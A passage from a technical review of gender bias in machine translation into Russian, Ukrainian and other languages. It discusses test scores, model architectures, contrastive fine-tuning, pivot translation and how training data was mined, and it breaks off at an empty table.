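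Larger models were not consistently more balanced. The 72-billion-parameter version of Tower+ scored far more masculine than the 9-billion version in both Russian and Serbian. EuroLLM showed the opposite pattern. Its score dropped from 66.7 in the 9-billion version to 35.5 in the 22-billion version for Russian, and from 56.9 to 22.9 for Serbian.

### Russian and Serbian compared

The average score was 33.8 in Russian and 39.0 in Serbian. For the 34 systems that translated into both, the averages were 34.0 and 39.6, but this difference comes almost entirely from ONLINE-G and the competition entry TranssionTranslate, which scored 44.7 in Russian and 98.3 in Serbian. Without these two systems, the difference is less than two points. Eighteen of the 34 systems had a more masculine score in Serbian, and 16 in Russian. There is little evidence here that either language makes systems favour men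 more.

Individual systems can still produce very different results in Russian and Serbian. ONLINE-G was balanced in Russian and almost always masculine in Serbian, while ONLINE-B was balanced only in Serbian. Google Translate showed a similar pattern to ONLINE-B on a separate set of 100 reviews, scoring 48.0 in Russian and 4.0 in Serbian, so ONLINE-B is probably Google Translate. In the earlier GEST test, about 93% of Google's Serbian translations were masculine. The texts are different, but the contrast is so large that it suggests Google has since changed its Serbian system.

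Mixed reviews were somewhat more common in Serbian (3.9%) than in Russian (2.5%). These are errors whatever the writer's gender, because the same person appears as a man in some sentences and a woman in others. Some inconsistent translations are also not labelled mixed. In one Serbian translation, the writer is masculine when interested in a product (*zainteresovan*) and feminine when buying it (*kupila*). The script labelled the review feminine because five of the seven gendered words were feminine, just over the 70% threshold.

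ONLINE-G produced 189 mixed reviews in Russian. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski did not investigate the cause, but a service that translates one sentence at a time could easily produce such reviews because it would have no record of the gender it used in earlier sentences.

### Balanced systems and product categories

Translations can be strongly stereotyped even when the score is near zero. The first two score columns below are averages over all systems, and the last two are for single systems in Russian.

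| Product category | Russian | Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 85.1 | 83.6 | 77 | 90 |
| Musical instruments | 84.5 | 82.5 | 74 | 89 |
| Automotive | 83.0 | 81.5 | 71 | 95 |
| Tools and home improvement | 63.2 | 60.9 | 33 | 91 |
| Sports and outdoors | 45.6 | 46.7 | 17 | 80 |
| Health and household | 21.9 | 26.9 | −31 | 87 |
| Home and kitchen | 19.7 | 30.3 | −22 | 84 |
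| Pet supplies | 5.5 | 19.0 | −52 | 76 |
| Baby products | −28.1 | −14.1 | −77 | 74 |
| Beauty and personal care | −42.7 | −27.6 | −73 | 70 |

Gemini's overall score of 1.7 is the average of ten category scores, most of them far from zero, because the positive and negative scores nearly cancel out. Its average for the top five categories in the table is 54. The gender Gemini gave the speaker depended on the product, whereas NLLB mostly used masculine forms and so scored high in every category.

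The averages for Russian and Serbian are almost identical in the most masculine categories. They differ by 13 to 15 points for pets, baby products and beauty, where Serbian is less feminine. Much of this difference again comes from ONLINE-G and TranssionTranslate. Without them, the gap for beauty products falls from 15 points to 7.

Human translators may have similar habits. In an earlier, much smaller study by Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, the translators chose the masculine more often overall, and none of them used the feminine in the 14 reviews of musical instruments. A system trained on such translations would learn the pattern even if many of the original reviewers were women.

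### The right translation for an unknown speaker

GENDER1PERSON can't show how often a system chooses the correct gender, because the English rarely reveals the writer's gender. Only 15 of the 1,000 reviews contain an explicit clue, such as "I was pregnant", and 14 of those 15 writers are women. Women may have more reason to mention their gender when reviewing baby products, so this doesn't show that most of the writers are women. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski say that no score is good or bad in itself.

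Choosing the speaker's gender at random gives an even split of masculine and feminine forms, but if half of all writers are women, it is wrong half the time, as often as always choosing the masculine. The random errors affect women and men equally, rather than only women.

Matching the share among real writers also has a problem. Suppose 80% of a product's reviewers are women and a system cannot tell who wrote which review.

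| The system's rule | Women given the wrong gender | Men given the wrong gender | All writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Half and half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Feminine in 80% of reviews | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Always feminine | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Always choosing the majority gender produces fewer errors than matching the real share of men and women, but it is what a stereotyping system does, and it gets every man's gender wrong. Reducing total errors and distributing them fairly are different goals, so a score based on one will penalise some systems that do well on the other. Real shares are also hard to find because they vary by product, country and website, and a system seldom has information about where a text came from.

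Some researchers count the masculine as correct because it is the grammatical default. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) tested Opus-MT and mBART-50 on sentences like "I used to work as a…" with 81 occupations. One of their two accuracy measures accepts only masculine translations when the English leaves gender open. Accuracy was 82.5–93.4% on these neutral sentences but only about 40% on sentences about a woman called Anne. The models score high on the neutral sentences because they default to the masculine, which also causes their errors about Anne.

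Neutral wording avoids guessing the speaker's gender, and it counts as correct in the mGeNTE test set, from the Italian research institute FBK, when gender is unknown. Neutral wording is sometimes easy in Russian. In *мне понравился телефон* ("I liked the phone"), the verb agrees with the phone and does not show the speaker's gender. But for "I bought it in May", a translator would need something like "the purchase took place in May", which is stiff for a product review. The plural also hides gender, as in Ukrainian *ми приїхали* ("we arrived"), and Ivanovs and colleagues note that nonbinary speakers generally use plural pronouns. However, most readers would take a plural in a review to mean that several people wrote it.

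A translation can also include both forms, as in Russian *я был/а разочарован/а* ("I was disappointed"). This works in a single sentence but becomes tiring in a review that uses "I" a dozen times. Two complete versions would be easier to read, and would be enough for most reviews because all the words about the writer take the same gender. A program that translates its user's own messages could let the user set their gender once and save the setting.

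If a system can show only one translation and neutral wording would sound unnatural, it has to guess the writer's gender, and it will sometimes guess wrong. Tests should at least distinguish these guesses from deliberate attempts to avoid guessing. The GENDER1PERSON script can't recognise forms like *был/а*, so it would label a review that uses them throughout "no gender", just as it would a review in which it missed every relevant word.

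## One network for many languages, separate networks and translation through English

M2M-100 translates between all its languages with one set of parameters, while Opus-MT mostly has a separate network for each language pair. Sharing parameters could make gender errors more common because the languages compete for them and because some languages, such as Turkish and Hungarian, rarely require the network to work out anyone's gender. On natural sentences, the 418-million-parameter M2M-100 had a much stronger masculine default than Opus-MT, but the two systems also differ in size and training text. Isolating the effect of sharing requires networks trained on the same text.

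### Shared and language-specific networks

Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, made such a comparison. They used proceedings of the European Parliament, with about two million sentence pairs for every combination of English, German, Spanish and French, to train three kinds of system:

- a bilingual network for each direction, like a typical Opus-MT model
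- a shared network, with one encoder and one decoder for all the languages, like M2M-100
- a language-specific system, with one encoder and one decoder per language, so that the same English encoder works with the German, Spanish and French decoders

The shared and language-specific systems had the same training text, but each bilingual network had only the text for its own language pair. The preprint *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* also includes versions with Russian, which add a million English-Russian sentence pairs to the training text. The table gives gender accuracy on WinoMT, followed by ΔG.

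| Target language | Bilingual | Shared | Language-specific | Shared, with Russian | Language-specific, with Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.1 / 5.7 | 53.9 / 23.6 | 56.3 / 17.5 | 51.7 / 28.5 | 65.5 / 8.6 |
| Spanish | 46.0 / 22.9 | 51.7 / 24.8 | 54.2 / 20.7 | 44.8 / 43.4 | 57.9 / 14.6 |
| French | 42.2 / 21.6 | 45.6 / 25.0 | 45.8 / 28.5 | 43.7 / 36.9 | 49.1 / 21.5 |
| Russian | 35.5 / 36.7 | | | 35.4 / 33.0 | 32.1 / 36.0 |

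The language-specific system was more accurate than the shared one in six of the seven comparisons, and Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that architecture affects gender bias. The largest differences, 13 to 14 points, were in German and Spanish when the systems included Russian. In German, these two systems both had a BLEU score of 22.1, so overall translation quality does not explain the difference.

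The 2022 version leaves out the Russian experiments, and without them the language-specific system leads by at most 2.5 points, which could be chance. Adding Russian raised that system's German accuracy by nine points, although its BLEU score barely changed and its German decoder never saw any Russian text. The researchers report one score per system, so it is unclear how much accuracy would vary between training runs.

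The language-specific system also has more parameters in total, because every language has its own encoder and decoder, each as large as the shared ones. The shared network may have been too small to handle all its languages, which would be less of a problem for a large M2M-100 model.

Separate bilingual networks did not consistently reduce bias either. The German one did well, but the Spanish and French ones had accuracies of 46% and 42%, both below the 47% that a system could score by ignoring every pronoun. In Russian, all three architectures scored between 32% and 36%. A network trained only on English and Russian did no better than the shared one, so sharing a network between languages is unlikely to be the main reason for the low Russian scores.

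### Gender information in the encoder and attention

Costa-jussà and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks, first testing how much information about a person's gender the encoder's vectors contain. In *The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design*, the word "The" has no gender of its own, so if its vector indicates a woman, the encoder must have added that information from the rest of the sentence.

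They trained a classifier on 1,000 WinoMT sentences to predict "male", "female" or "neutral" from the encoder's vector for either "The" or the occupation noun, and tested it on the other 2,888 sentences. The classifier was more accurate with the language-specific encoders than with the shared one, which fits the translation results.

Among the bilingual networks, the English-German encoder gave the best result by about 30%. All the encoders read English, so the target language evidently affects how much gender information an encoder learns to keep. This makes it hard to attribute an error to the encoder or the target language alone. It is also unclear why German has this effect when Spanish and French require gender just as often.

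The classifier's results don't fully explain the changes in ΔG. Adding Russian changed those results by at most three percent, but it raised ΔG in Spanish from 25 to 43 for the shared network and lowered it from 21 to 15 for the language-specific system.

The researchers' second explanation is attention, the mechanism by which the decoder draws on the encoder's vectors. When the decoder writes a token, each source word i contributes a vector f(hᵢ) multiplied by a weight αᵢ. They measured the word's share of the total:

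share of word i = ‖αᵢ f(hᵢ)‖ / Σⱼ ‖αⱼ f(hⱼ)‖

When generating the first token of the translation, usually the article, the shared network relied more on "The" and the occupation, while the language-specific system relied more on the rest of the sentence, which includes the pronoun. Costa-jussà and colleagues argue that the shared network was at a disadvantage both because it concentrated on those two words and because their vectors contained little gender information.

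The two versions of the study explain the bilingual Spanish network's low accuracy with opposite attention patterns. The preprint attributes it to attention that was spread too widely, based on the decoder's second layer. The 2022 version describes attention that was too concentrated on "The", with an example from layer 5. Both descriptions could be true of their layers, but attention is weak evidence about the cause if either pattern can be used to explain low accuracy.

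Some errors the preprint reports have simpler causes. All the systems that translated into Russian often made male mechanics feminine, apparently by confusing *механик* (mechanic) with *механика*, the branch of physics. Opus-MT's Ukrainian *механіка* for a female mechanic may be the same mistake.

### M2M-100, SMaLL-100 and NLLB-200

If sharing one network among many languages were the main problem, a network with more languages should do worse than one of the same size with fewer. Lee and colleagues provide a rough test by comparing the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 with SMaLL-100, a smaller model trained to imitate it, and with a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200, which covers 200 languages. The scores are averages over ten target languages, and spBLEU is a version of BLEU designed for comparing many languages.

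| System | spBLEU | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 32.0 | 46.3% | 31.4 | 9.9 |
| M2M-100 | 34.6 | 49.7% | 26.9 | 18.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 40.9 | 62.4% | 9.4 | 24.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 27.0 | 54.3% | 21.1 | 25.0 |

NLLB-200 covers twice as many languages as M2M-100 in a network of nearly the same size, but its ΔG is only about a third as large. A shared network therefore need not have a strong masculine default. NLLB-200's training text is also different, and Meta distilled this version from a larger model, so the comparison does not show why its ΔG is smaller.

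Translation quality and gender scores correlated strongly across Lee and colleagues' seven models, and also within each target language, although accuracy rose faster with quality in some languages than in others. But the seven models come from only three families, and models in the same family share much of their training, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they would be from seven independent models. ChatGPT did not fit the pattern. Its spBLEU score, which Lee and colleagues took from another study, was the lowest in the table, but its gender accuracy was higher than M2M-100's.

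### Training the encoder to separate "he" from "she"

Lee and colleagues suspected that these models make gender errors because the encoder does not put enough information about *she* into the vector for a word like "doctor". They designed a short additional training procedure to correct this:

1. They collected English-German sentence pairs in which the English contains words for only one gender, such as "he" or "mother". They used 86,431 pairs for each gender.
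2. The encoder converts each English sentence into vectors, which they average into a single vector for the sentence.
3. A contrastive loss rewards the network for giving similar vectors to sentences of the same gender and different vectors to sentences of opposite genders.
4. Two other losses preserve translation quality. One rewards correct translations, and the other penalises departures from the original model's predictions.

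For a sentence with vector hᵢ, the contrastive loss is:

Lᵢ = −Σ₊ log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, h₊) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(hᵢ, h) / τ) ]

Here h₊ is the vector of a sentence with the same gender. The sum in the denominator covers the comparison sentences of both genders, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant. The full training loss is:

L = 0.6 × translation loss + 0.4 × distillation loss + contrastive loss

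M2M-100 needed only 400 training steps with eight sentence pairs each. Its average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 71.4%, ΔG fell from about 27 to 6, and ΔS from 18 to 7. Translation quality, measured on a slightly larger set of languages, dropped slightly from 35.5 to 34.9 spBLEU. NLLB-200 improved from 61.7% to 78.2%.

An experiment with SMaLL-100 gives further evidence that the encoder is a cause of the bias. The model's accuracy started at 46.2%. Training on the same gender-balanced text raised it to 52.0% with only the translation loss and to 63.5% with only the contrastive loss, close to the 67.4% of the full method. The contrastive loss changes only the encoder, so the decoder must already have been able to produce many of the missing feminine forms.

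The second replaced the German training text with Turkish. Turkish has no grammatical gender, and its pronoun *o* means both "he" and "she", so the decoder could not learn any feminine nouns from the Turkish translations. Accuracy still rose considerably in all ten target languages and averaged only 3.6 points lower than after training on German. Lee and colleagues used talks from the same collection for both languages, so a difference in topic is unlikely to have affected the comparison.

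Ordinary training on translations improved accuracy mainly in the language used for training. Training on 388 handcrafted English-German sentences raised SMaLL-100's accuracy by 21 points in German but only 8 in the other languages. The contrastive method raised it by 27 points in German and over 20 in the others.

### Why the Slavic languages gained less

Lee and colleagues publish scores by language only for SMaLL-100. Each cell gives gender accuracy followed by ΔG, except in the last column, which gives the change in accuracy.

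| Target language | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.3 / 26.4 | 85.5 / −5.1 | 32 |
| French | 50.3 / 24.3 | 78.4 / −7.8 | 28 |
| German | 57.4 / 24.2 | 84.8 / −3.7 | 27 |
| Italian | 40.7 / 38.2 | 67.4 / −2.5 | 27 |
| Czech | 48.9 / 35.5 | 67.4 / 9.7 | 19 |
| Polish | 44.2 / 42.3 | 61.1 / 14.4 | 17 |
| Ukrainian | 38.8 / 35.5 | 52.5 / 15.0 | 14 |
| Russian | 35.8 / 27.0 | 46.8 / 10.8 | 11 |

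All four Slavic languages gained less than any of the Western European ones. The average gap between the two groups widened from about nine points to 22. One encoder serves all eight languages, so the remaining gap probably comes mainly from the decoder, the supply of feminine nouns or the scoring. ΔG also stayed above zero only in the Slavic languages. (The negative values elsewhere may only reflect WinoMT's neutral sentences.)

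A second test set, MT-GenEval, gives a very different ranking. It consists of realistic sentences in a masculine and a feminine version, each with a human translation. The scoring marks an output wrong if it contains words that occur only in the translation for the opposite gender. A noun like *врач* ("doctor"), which can appear in both Russian translations, therefore doesn't count against a system, but a masculine verb about a woman does.

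| Accuracy on MT-GenEval | Russian | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100, before | 68.7% | 62.3% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| SMaLL-100, after | 84.7% | 76.0% | 72.7% | 65.3% | 71.7% |

Russian ranked last on WinoMT but ranks first on MT-GenEval, where its gain of 16 points is about average. Some of this lead may be undeserved, because MT-GenEval also counts a bad translation as correct if it contains none of the listed words. Even so, Russian's gain on WinoMT is probably small largely because of how WinoMT scores nouns. MT-GenEval does not cover Czech, Polish or Ukrainian, so it cannot show whether the same is true of them.

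The improvement on WinoMT is also less than it seems, because the method affects everyone in the sentence. Lee and colleagues checked the second person in each sentence, such as the nurse in *The doctor asked the nurse to help her*, whose gender the English leaves open. The "accuracy" they report for this person, which presumably means a match with the pronoun's gender, rose from 48.6% to 72.7%, higher than the 67.4% for the person the pronoun refers to.

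The fine-tuned model has apparently learned to detect that a sentence mentions a woman, but not which person she is. This is predictable, because the loss compares whole sentences. If a sentence describes a female doctor and a male nurse, the model could still translate the nurse as female, this time because the sentence also mentions a woman.

### Whether the models follow the pronoun

A model can have high gender accuracy without using the pronoun, because defaults and stereotypes also produce correct answers. The *he* and *she* sentence pairs in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* avoid this problem, because a model that does not use the pronoun gets every pair wrong. Manna and colleagues later ran the same English-Italian test on Llama 2 and two models built from it, TowerBase and TowerInstruct.

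| Model | Pairs translated correctly | Share of these in occupations associated with women |
|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 6.1% | 82% |
| TowerBase | 12.3% | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 13.1% | 73% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million) | 30.2% | 69% |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 50% |
| mBART | 38.5% | 62% |

The two networks that share parameters among many languages, NLLB-200 and mBART, matched the pronoun's gender five to six times as often as Opus-MT, which translates only from English to Italian. They are also about eight times as large, so this does not prove that sharing helps, but it makes it unlikely that sharing generally prevents a model from using gender information. Neither test included M2M-100.

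Even the best model changed the noun correctly in fewer than 40% of pairs. In the 2025 test, no model produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. Only TowerInstruct had its successes split almost equally between occupations associated with men and those associated with women.

The researchers also measured attention from the occupation noun to the pronoun. If attention were divided evenly in a 13-word sentence, each word would have a weight of 0.08. Each encoder layer has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. In Opus-MT's encoder, only one head, in the second layer, clearly exceeded 0.08. NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two, in deeper layers. Attention to *she* was generally stronger and more concentrated than attention to *he*. This would make sense if the models needed a strong signal only to depart from the masculine default.

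These measurements cover only the pairs that a model translated correctly, about 97 for Opus-MT, so they do not show whether attention was weaker when the model failed. The later experiment gives better evidence about cause. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after training to follow translation instructions. The most responsive head's attention to *she* rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, but the share of correct pairs fell slightly. In TowerInstruct, attention rose only a little more, to 0.19, while the share of correct pairs tripled. More attention to the pronoun is therefore not enough to correct the translation, and this weakens the case that attention explains the shared network's errors.

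Studies of other kinds of translation have found similar results. *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (Wisniewski and colleagues, 2022) found gender information in every token's vectors, in both the encoder and the decoder of a French-to-English model. The researchers also altered these vectors and concluded that gender passes from source to translation by several routes. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) examined models that translate recorded speech. Some translations had the wrong gender even though a classifier could correctly identify the speaker's gender from the model's internal vectors.

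Errors are likely when the encoder loses the pronoun's gender information, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is common in multilingual models. But a decoder strongly biased toward masculine forms can also override gender information that the encoder has kept.

### Translation through a bridge language

Many systems translate between two non-English languages by first translating into English, a method called pivoting. This can remove gender that the original text made explicit. A Polish woman who writes *kupiłam telefon* ("I bought a phone") marks her gender on the verb. The English translation loses this information, so the system has to choose between the Russian masculine *купил* and feminine *купила* without it.

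*On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that Google Translate turned Bulgarian *Щастлива съм* ("I am happy", said by a woman) into a French sentence with the masculine adjective, most likely because it translated through English.

M2M-100 translates directly, so the source sentence's gender marking can at least reach the decoder. *Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023) tested how much this helps, using small models built for the study. Each model learned from TED talks to translate between one bridge language (English, German or Spanish) and nine others. The models were then tested on translation between French and Italian, which both mark gender, without having seen any French-Italian text in training.

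Each model then translated the test sentences in two ways, either directly or in two steps through its bridge language. The test set has 278 sentences, which the researchers used in both directions. They compared each gender-marked word with a correct human translation and with a version in which its gender had been reversed:

accuracy = correct matches / (correct matches + reversed matches + other words)

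Synonyms count as "other words" and lower the score, so the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Each cell gives accuracy for direct translation, then accuracy for translation through the bridge language.

| Words about | Bridge language | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | English | 20.2 / 19.2 | 48.2 / 48.7 |
| The speaker | German | 15.1 / 18.4 | 51.1 / 49.8 |
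| The speaker | Spanish | 23.8 / 29.4 | 50.6 / 45.7 |
| Someone else | English | 42.8 / 39.8 | 56.7 / 58.3 |
| Someone else | German | 40.4 / 43.6 | 50.1 / 55.6 |
| Someone else | Spanish | 49.6 / 45.3 | 57.7 / 55.0 |

For women talking about themselves, direct translation with the English-trained model was hardly more accurate than translation through English (20.2% compared with 19.2%), although every source sentence showed the speaker's gender. The training probably explains this. The model does not need the speaker's gender to translate Italian *ero stanca* ("I was tired", said by a woman) into English, and when it learns to translate "I was tired" into French, the English sentence does not show the speaker's gender. Training therefore does little to teach the model to transfer this information from Italian to French, even though the model can later translate directly between them.

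With Spanish as the bridge, *estaba cansada* keeps the speaker's gender at both stages. Accuracy for women was higher than with English, especially in two-step translation (29.4%). Cabrera and Niehues expected German to help as well, because it has grammatical gender, but for speakers it did no better than English, since a sentence like *ich war müde* doesn't show the speaker's gender either. Grammatical gender in the bridge language is not enough if the language doesn't mark gender in the same kind of sentence.

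When the words referred to someone else, such as "my dad", the results were better and the method mattered less. English often preserves the gender in these sentences too, in a pronoun or a word like "dad". Direct translation had a slightly smaller relative gap between men and women with all three bridge languages. Only 64 of the test sentences have a woman talking about herself, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

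Cabrera and Niehues obtained these scores after making the model's encoder vectors depend less on the source language. They removed a connection that ties each vector to its position in the sentence, and trained the encoder to prevent a classifier from identifying the language. Without either change, the direct translations matched the correct and gender-reversed versions equally well. Making the vectors more similar across languages therefore improved gender accuracy here, whereas Costa-jussà and colleagues had the best results when each language had its own encoder. The findings are compatible because Cabrera and Niehues tested a language pair missing from the training text, where better translation in general may also have improved gender accuracy.

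### German as the source language

A German source sentence can specify gender twice, in the noun and in the pronoun. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* used 288 German sentences to test five commercial translation services and the language model GPT-4o-mini. In one sentence, *die Managerin* (the female manager) fires a male cleaner "because she was mad". Google Translate still translated *die Managerin* into Spanish as *el gerente*, a male manager.

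Michelle Kappl, who ran the test, published accuracy figures both with and without the nouns whose gender the software could not identify. The averages below cover all six systems, and the last column is calculated from the two accuracy figures.

| Target language | Accuracy | Without unread nouns | Share of unread nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79% | 87% | 9% |
| French | 76% | 84% | 9% |
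| Italian | 62% | 76% | 19% |
| Ukrainian | 50% | 65% | 24% |
| Russian | 45% | 61% | 26% |

The share of unread nouns in Russian matches the higher of the two rates estimated for the 2020 WinoMT test. Excluding unread nouns reduces the gap between the Romance and Slavic languages from 25 points to 19.

Measurement error may also explain part of the remaining gap. Excluding unread nouns, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 99.0% in Spanish and 66.5% in Russian. Using masculine nouns like *врач* for women could lower the Russian accuracy, but it would also produce a large ΔG, and GPT-4o-mini's ΔG was only 6.3. If both Russian scores were correct, it translated about a quarter of the men as women, which is implausible for a system that is almost perfect in Spanish.

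Each sentence contains one man and one woman, so if the alignment program picks the wrong person's noun, the gender will appear reversed. The program learns from the translations it is given, and 288 sentences are very few for a language with as many word forms as Russian. Kappl says alignment problems are a likely reason for the unread nouns, but suggests that a lack of Russian user data could explain GPT-4o-mini's unusual Russian results.

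The older services' errors in Spanish and French are better evidence of bias, since the scoring works well there. Google Translate was right in only 78% of the Spanish sentences with a readable noun. Kappl attributes the errors to the models and their training data, because the German sentences made the gender clear. However, some of the services may translate through English. *Die Managerin* would then become "the manager", leaving only "she" to show her gender, and the sentence would be as difficult as one from WinoMT. The companies do not disclose enough about their systems to rule this out.

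### What M2M-100 can preserve

M2M-100 has an advantage over Cabrera and Niehues' models because many of its training sentences pair two languages other than English. If some of them pair two Slavic languages, the network can learn directly that Polish *kupiłam* corresponds to Russian *купила*. Direct translation should help most when both languages mark gender and English does not. It could also preserve the gender marked by the verb ending in *врач сказала* ("the doctor said", about a woman), which translation through English would lose.

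Direct translation cannot add information that the source lacks. *Ich war müde* leaves the speaker's gender open whether or not the translation goes through English, so a system translating it into Czech still has to guess. Direct translation also doesn't remove the decoder's bias toward masculine forms, which can make the output masculine even when the source clearly refers to a woman.

None of these experiments measured M2M-100's gender accuracy between two non-English languages, and none tested gender in translation from one Slavic language to another. Lena Cabrera Pérez's master's thesis *It Wasn't He* (2023), the source of the French-Italian experiment, included Russian in its tests of translation quality but not in its gender tests. It is therefore unknown how much of its theoretical advantage M2M-100 achieves in practice.

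## Training text and the frequency of feminine forms

A translation model's bias toward masculine forms comes largely from its training text. If a language has little text, or text with few feminine nouns, a model could translate references to women badly regardless of the language's grammar. Opus-MT and M2M-100 were trained on very different collections of text, and the amount in each varies greatly by language.

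### Text for Opus-MT

OPUS, the collection used to train Opus-MT, gathers translated texts that other organisations have published. It contains about 20 billion sentences and sentence fragments in more than 600 languages, according to *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT* (Tiedemann, Aulamo and colleagues, 2022). A few languages supply most of the text. The sources of a large compilation from OPUS, listed in *The Tatoeba Translation Challenge* (Tiedemann, 2020), include the following.

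| Kind of text | Examples |
|---|---|
| Parliament and international organisations | European Parliament, United Nations |
| Film and television subtitles | OpenSubtitles |
| Web pages | ParaCrawl |
| Software menus and manuals | GNOME, KDE, Ubuntu |
| Talks, books and religious texts | TED, the Bible |

The largest language pair in this compilation is English and French, with over 180 million sentence pairs. The mix of texts also differs by language. The European Parliament collection includes neither Russian nor Ukrainian, because they are not official EU languages. Russian, French and Spanish are official languages of the United Nations. Tiedemann and colleagues warn that the kinds of text available for a language pair affect the models trained on it.

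Opus-MT learns from separate sentences. An English text might read *The doctor arrived late. She was tired*, with a Spanish translation that begins *La doctora llegó tarde*. The first sentence pair links "doctor" to *doctora* but leaves out the pronoun that explains the feminine form. From many such pairs, a model learns how often translators used each form, so it learns a masculine default if most of the doctors in the text are men.

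### How Facebook AI mined text for M2M-100

Most of M2M-100's sentence pairs came from an automatic search of the web. A network called LASER converts sentences in different languages into vectors, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Two projects used LASER to find probable translations. CCAligned first finds web pages that are translations of each other and then pairs sentences within them. CCMatrix compares all the sentences in one language with all those in another, regardless of which pages they came from.

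Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019), in *CCMatrix*, kept a pair only if the two sentences were clearly more similar to each other than to their other close matches:

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / average similarity of x and y to their nearest neighbours

Schwenk and colleagues used 16 neighbours for each sentence and a minimum margin of 1.06. Translations with the wrong gender could pass this test. Suppose *She is a doctor* has a similarity of 0.90 to the correct Spanish sentence and 0.89 to the masculine version, and the average similarity to the neighbours is 0.82. The margins are then 1.10 and 1.09, so both versions pass. Pairs like the second would weaken the link between *she* and feminine nouns. It is unclear how common such pairs are, because they tested the mined text by training translation models on it but did not check gender.

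Translation software produced some of the text on the web, a problem that *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) investigated using CCMatrix. A model trained on this text could learn the masculine defaults of older systems.

Mining every language pair would have taken too much computation, so Fan and colleagues divided the 100 languages into 14 groups, mostly by similarity, and mined all the pairs within each group. They also chose one to three "bridge" languages per group, 26 in total, and mined these against each other. They then mined every language against English. The resulting dataset covers 2,200 translation directions, and 74% of the text does not involve English.

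Because the Slavic languages were grouped, M2M-100 learned from direct translations between languages such as Polish and Russian. In these translations, verbs in both sentences can show the speaker's gender.

### Amounts of text by language

The table gives the number of sentence pairs, in millions, in the 2019 version of CCMatrix. The last column totals the pairs with all the languages mined against each other, including English.

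| Language | Pairs with English | Pairs with any language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.1 | 619 |
| Spanish | 86.3 | 573 |
| Russian | 72.4 | 475 |
| German | 67.3 | 497 |
| Italian | 31.3 | 368 |
| Polish | 16.0 | 267 |
| Czech | 9.8 | 228 |
| Ukrainian | 1.6 | 89 |

M2M-100 used an extended version of CCMatrix, so these figures are only a rough guide to its training text. CCMatrix grew from 4.5 billion sentence pairs to 10.8 billion in the version that *CCMatrix* (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2021) describes. Ukrainian probably still had the least text of the eight languages, since it is the only one missing from Fan and colleagues' list of languages with more than 100 million sentences.

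Over a third of the Ukrainian pairs, 31.2 million, are with Russian, about 20 times as many as with English. M2M-100 may therefore have learned much of its Ukrainian from Russian sentences, which often show a person's gender in a verb or adjective as well as in a pronoun. That would help it learn Ukrainian feminine forms, but not necessarily how to choose them when only an English *she* shows the gender.

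Fan and colleagues also made the training less uneven by using smaller languages more often than their share of the text would suggest. They raised each language's share p to the power of one fifth:

adjusted share ∝ p^(1/5)

Russian has 5.4 times as much text as Ukrainian by the 2019 totals. After the adjustment, M2M-100's training would sample Russian only 5.4^(1/5), or 1.4, times as often. But repeating the same Ukrainian sentences adds no new feminine nouns.

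### Whether more text means better gender scores

The amount of text in a language does not predict its gender scores well. On BUG, Levy and colleagues' set of natural sentences, M2M-100 had its smallest ΔG in Spanish and German, which both have plenty of text. But its largest ΔG was in Russian, which has more text paired with English than German does. Its ΔG was almost the same in Italian, Czech and Ukrainian (48.4 to 48.6), although Italian has about 20 times as much text paired with English as Ukrainian does.

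The WinoMT results are similar. Russian has 45 times as much text with English as Ukrainian, but in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' main results M2M-100's gender accuracy was 48.5% in Russian and 47.8% in Ukrainian. French has slightly more text than Spanish, but its accuracy was about nine points lower. (These figures probably cover only the stereotypical sentences.)

The similar scores in Russian and Ukrainian are weaker evidence than they seem, because unread nouns and default-masculine nouns like *врач* probably lower the Russian score more. If M2M-100 is actually better in Russian than in Ukrainian, the extra Russian training text could be one reason.

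General translation quality does not rise in proportion to the amount of text either. Schwenk and colleagues trained a separate model for each language pair on the mined text alone. On a test set of TED talks, translation from English scored 21.9 BLEU into Russian and 19.2 into Ukrainian. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the Ukrainian model was evidently usable with only 1.6 million sentence pairs. This may be enough text to learn common grammar but too little to learn the feminine form of every occupation.

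The total amount of training text is therefore a crude measure. How often the required feminine forms appear in that text, and in what contexts, should matter more.

### Counts of masculine and feminine words

In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023), Muller, Alastruey and colleagues counted gendered words in 55 languages. They started with about ten common English nouns in each of three categories, masculine (such as "man"), feminine ("mother") and unspecified ("person"), and had native speakers translate them. A program then counted these words in different collections of text.

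The table gives the number of matches per 10,000 words. Common Crawl is a large collection of web pages and the original source of CCMatrix. NTREX consists of English news texts and their translations.

| Language | Common Crawl: feminine | Common Crawl: masculine | NTREX: feminine | NTREX: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
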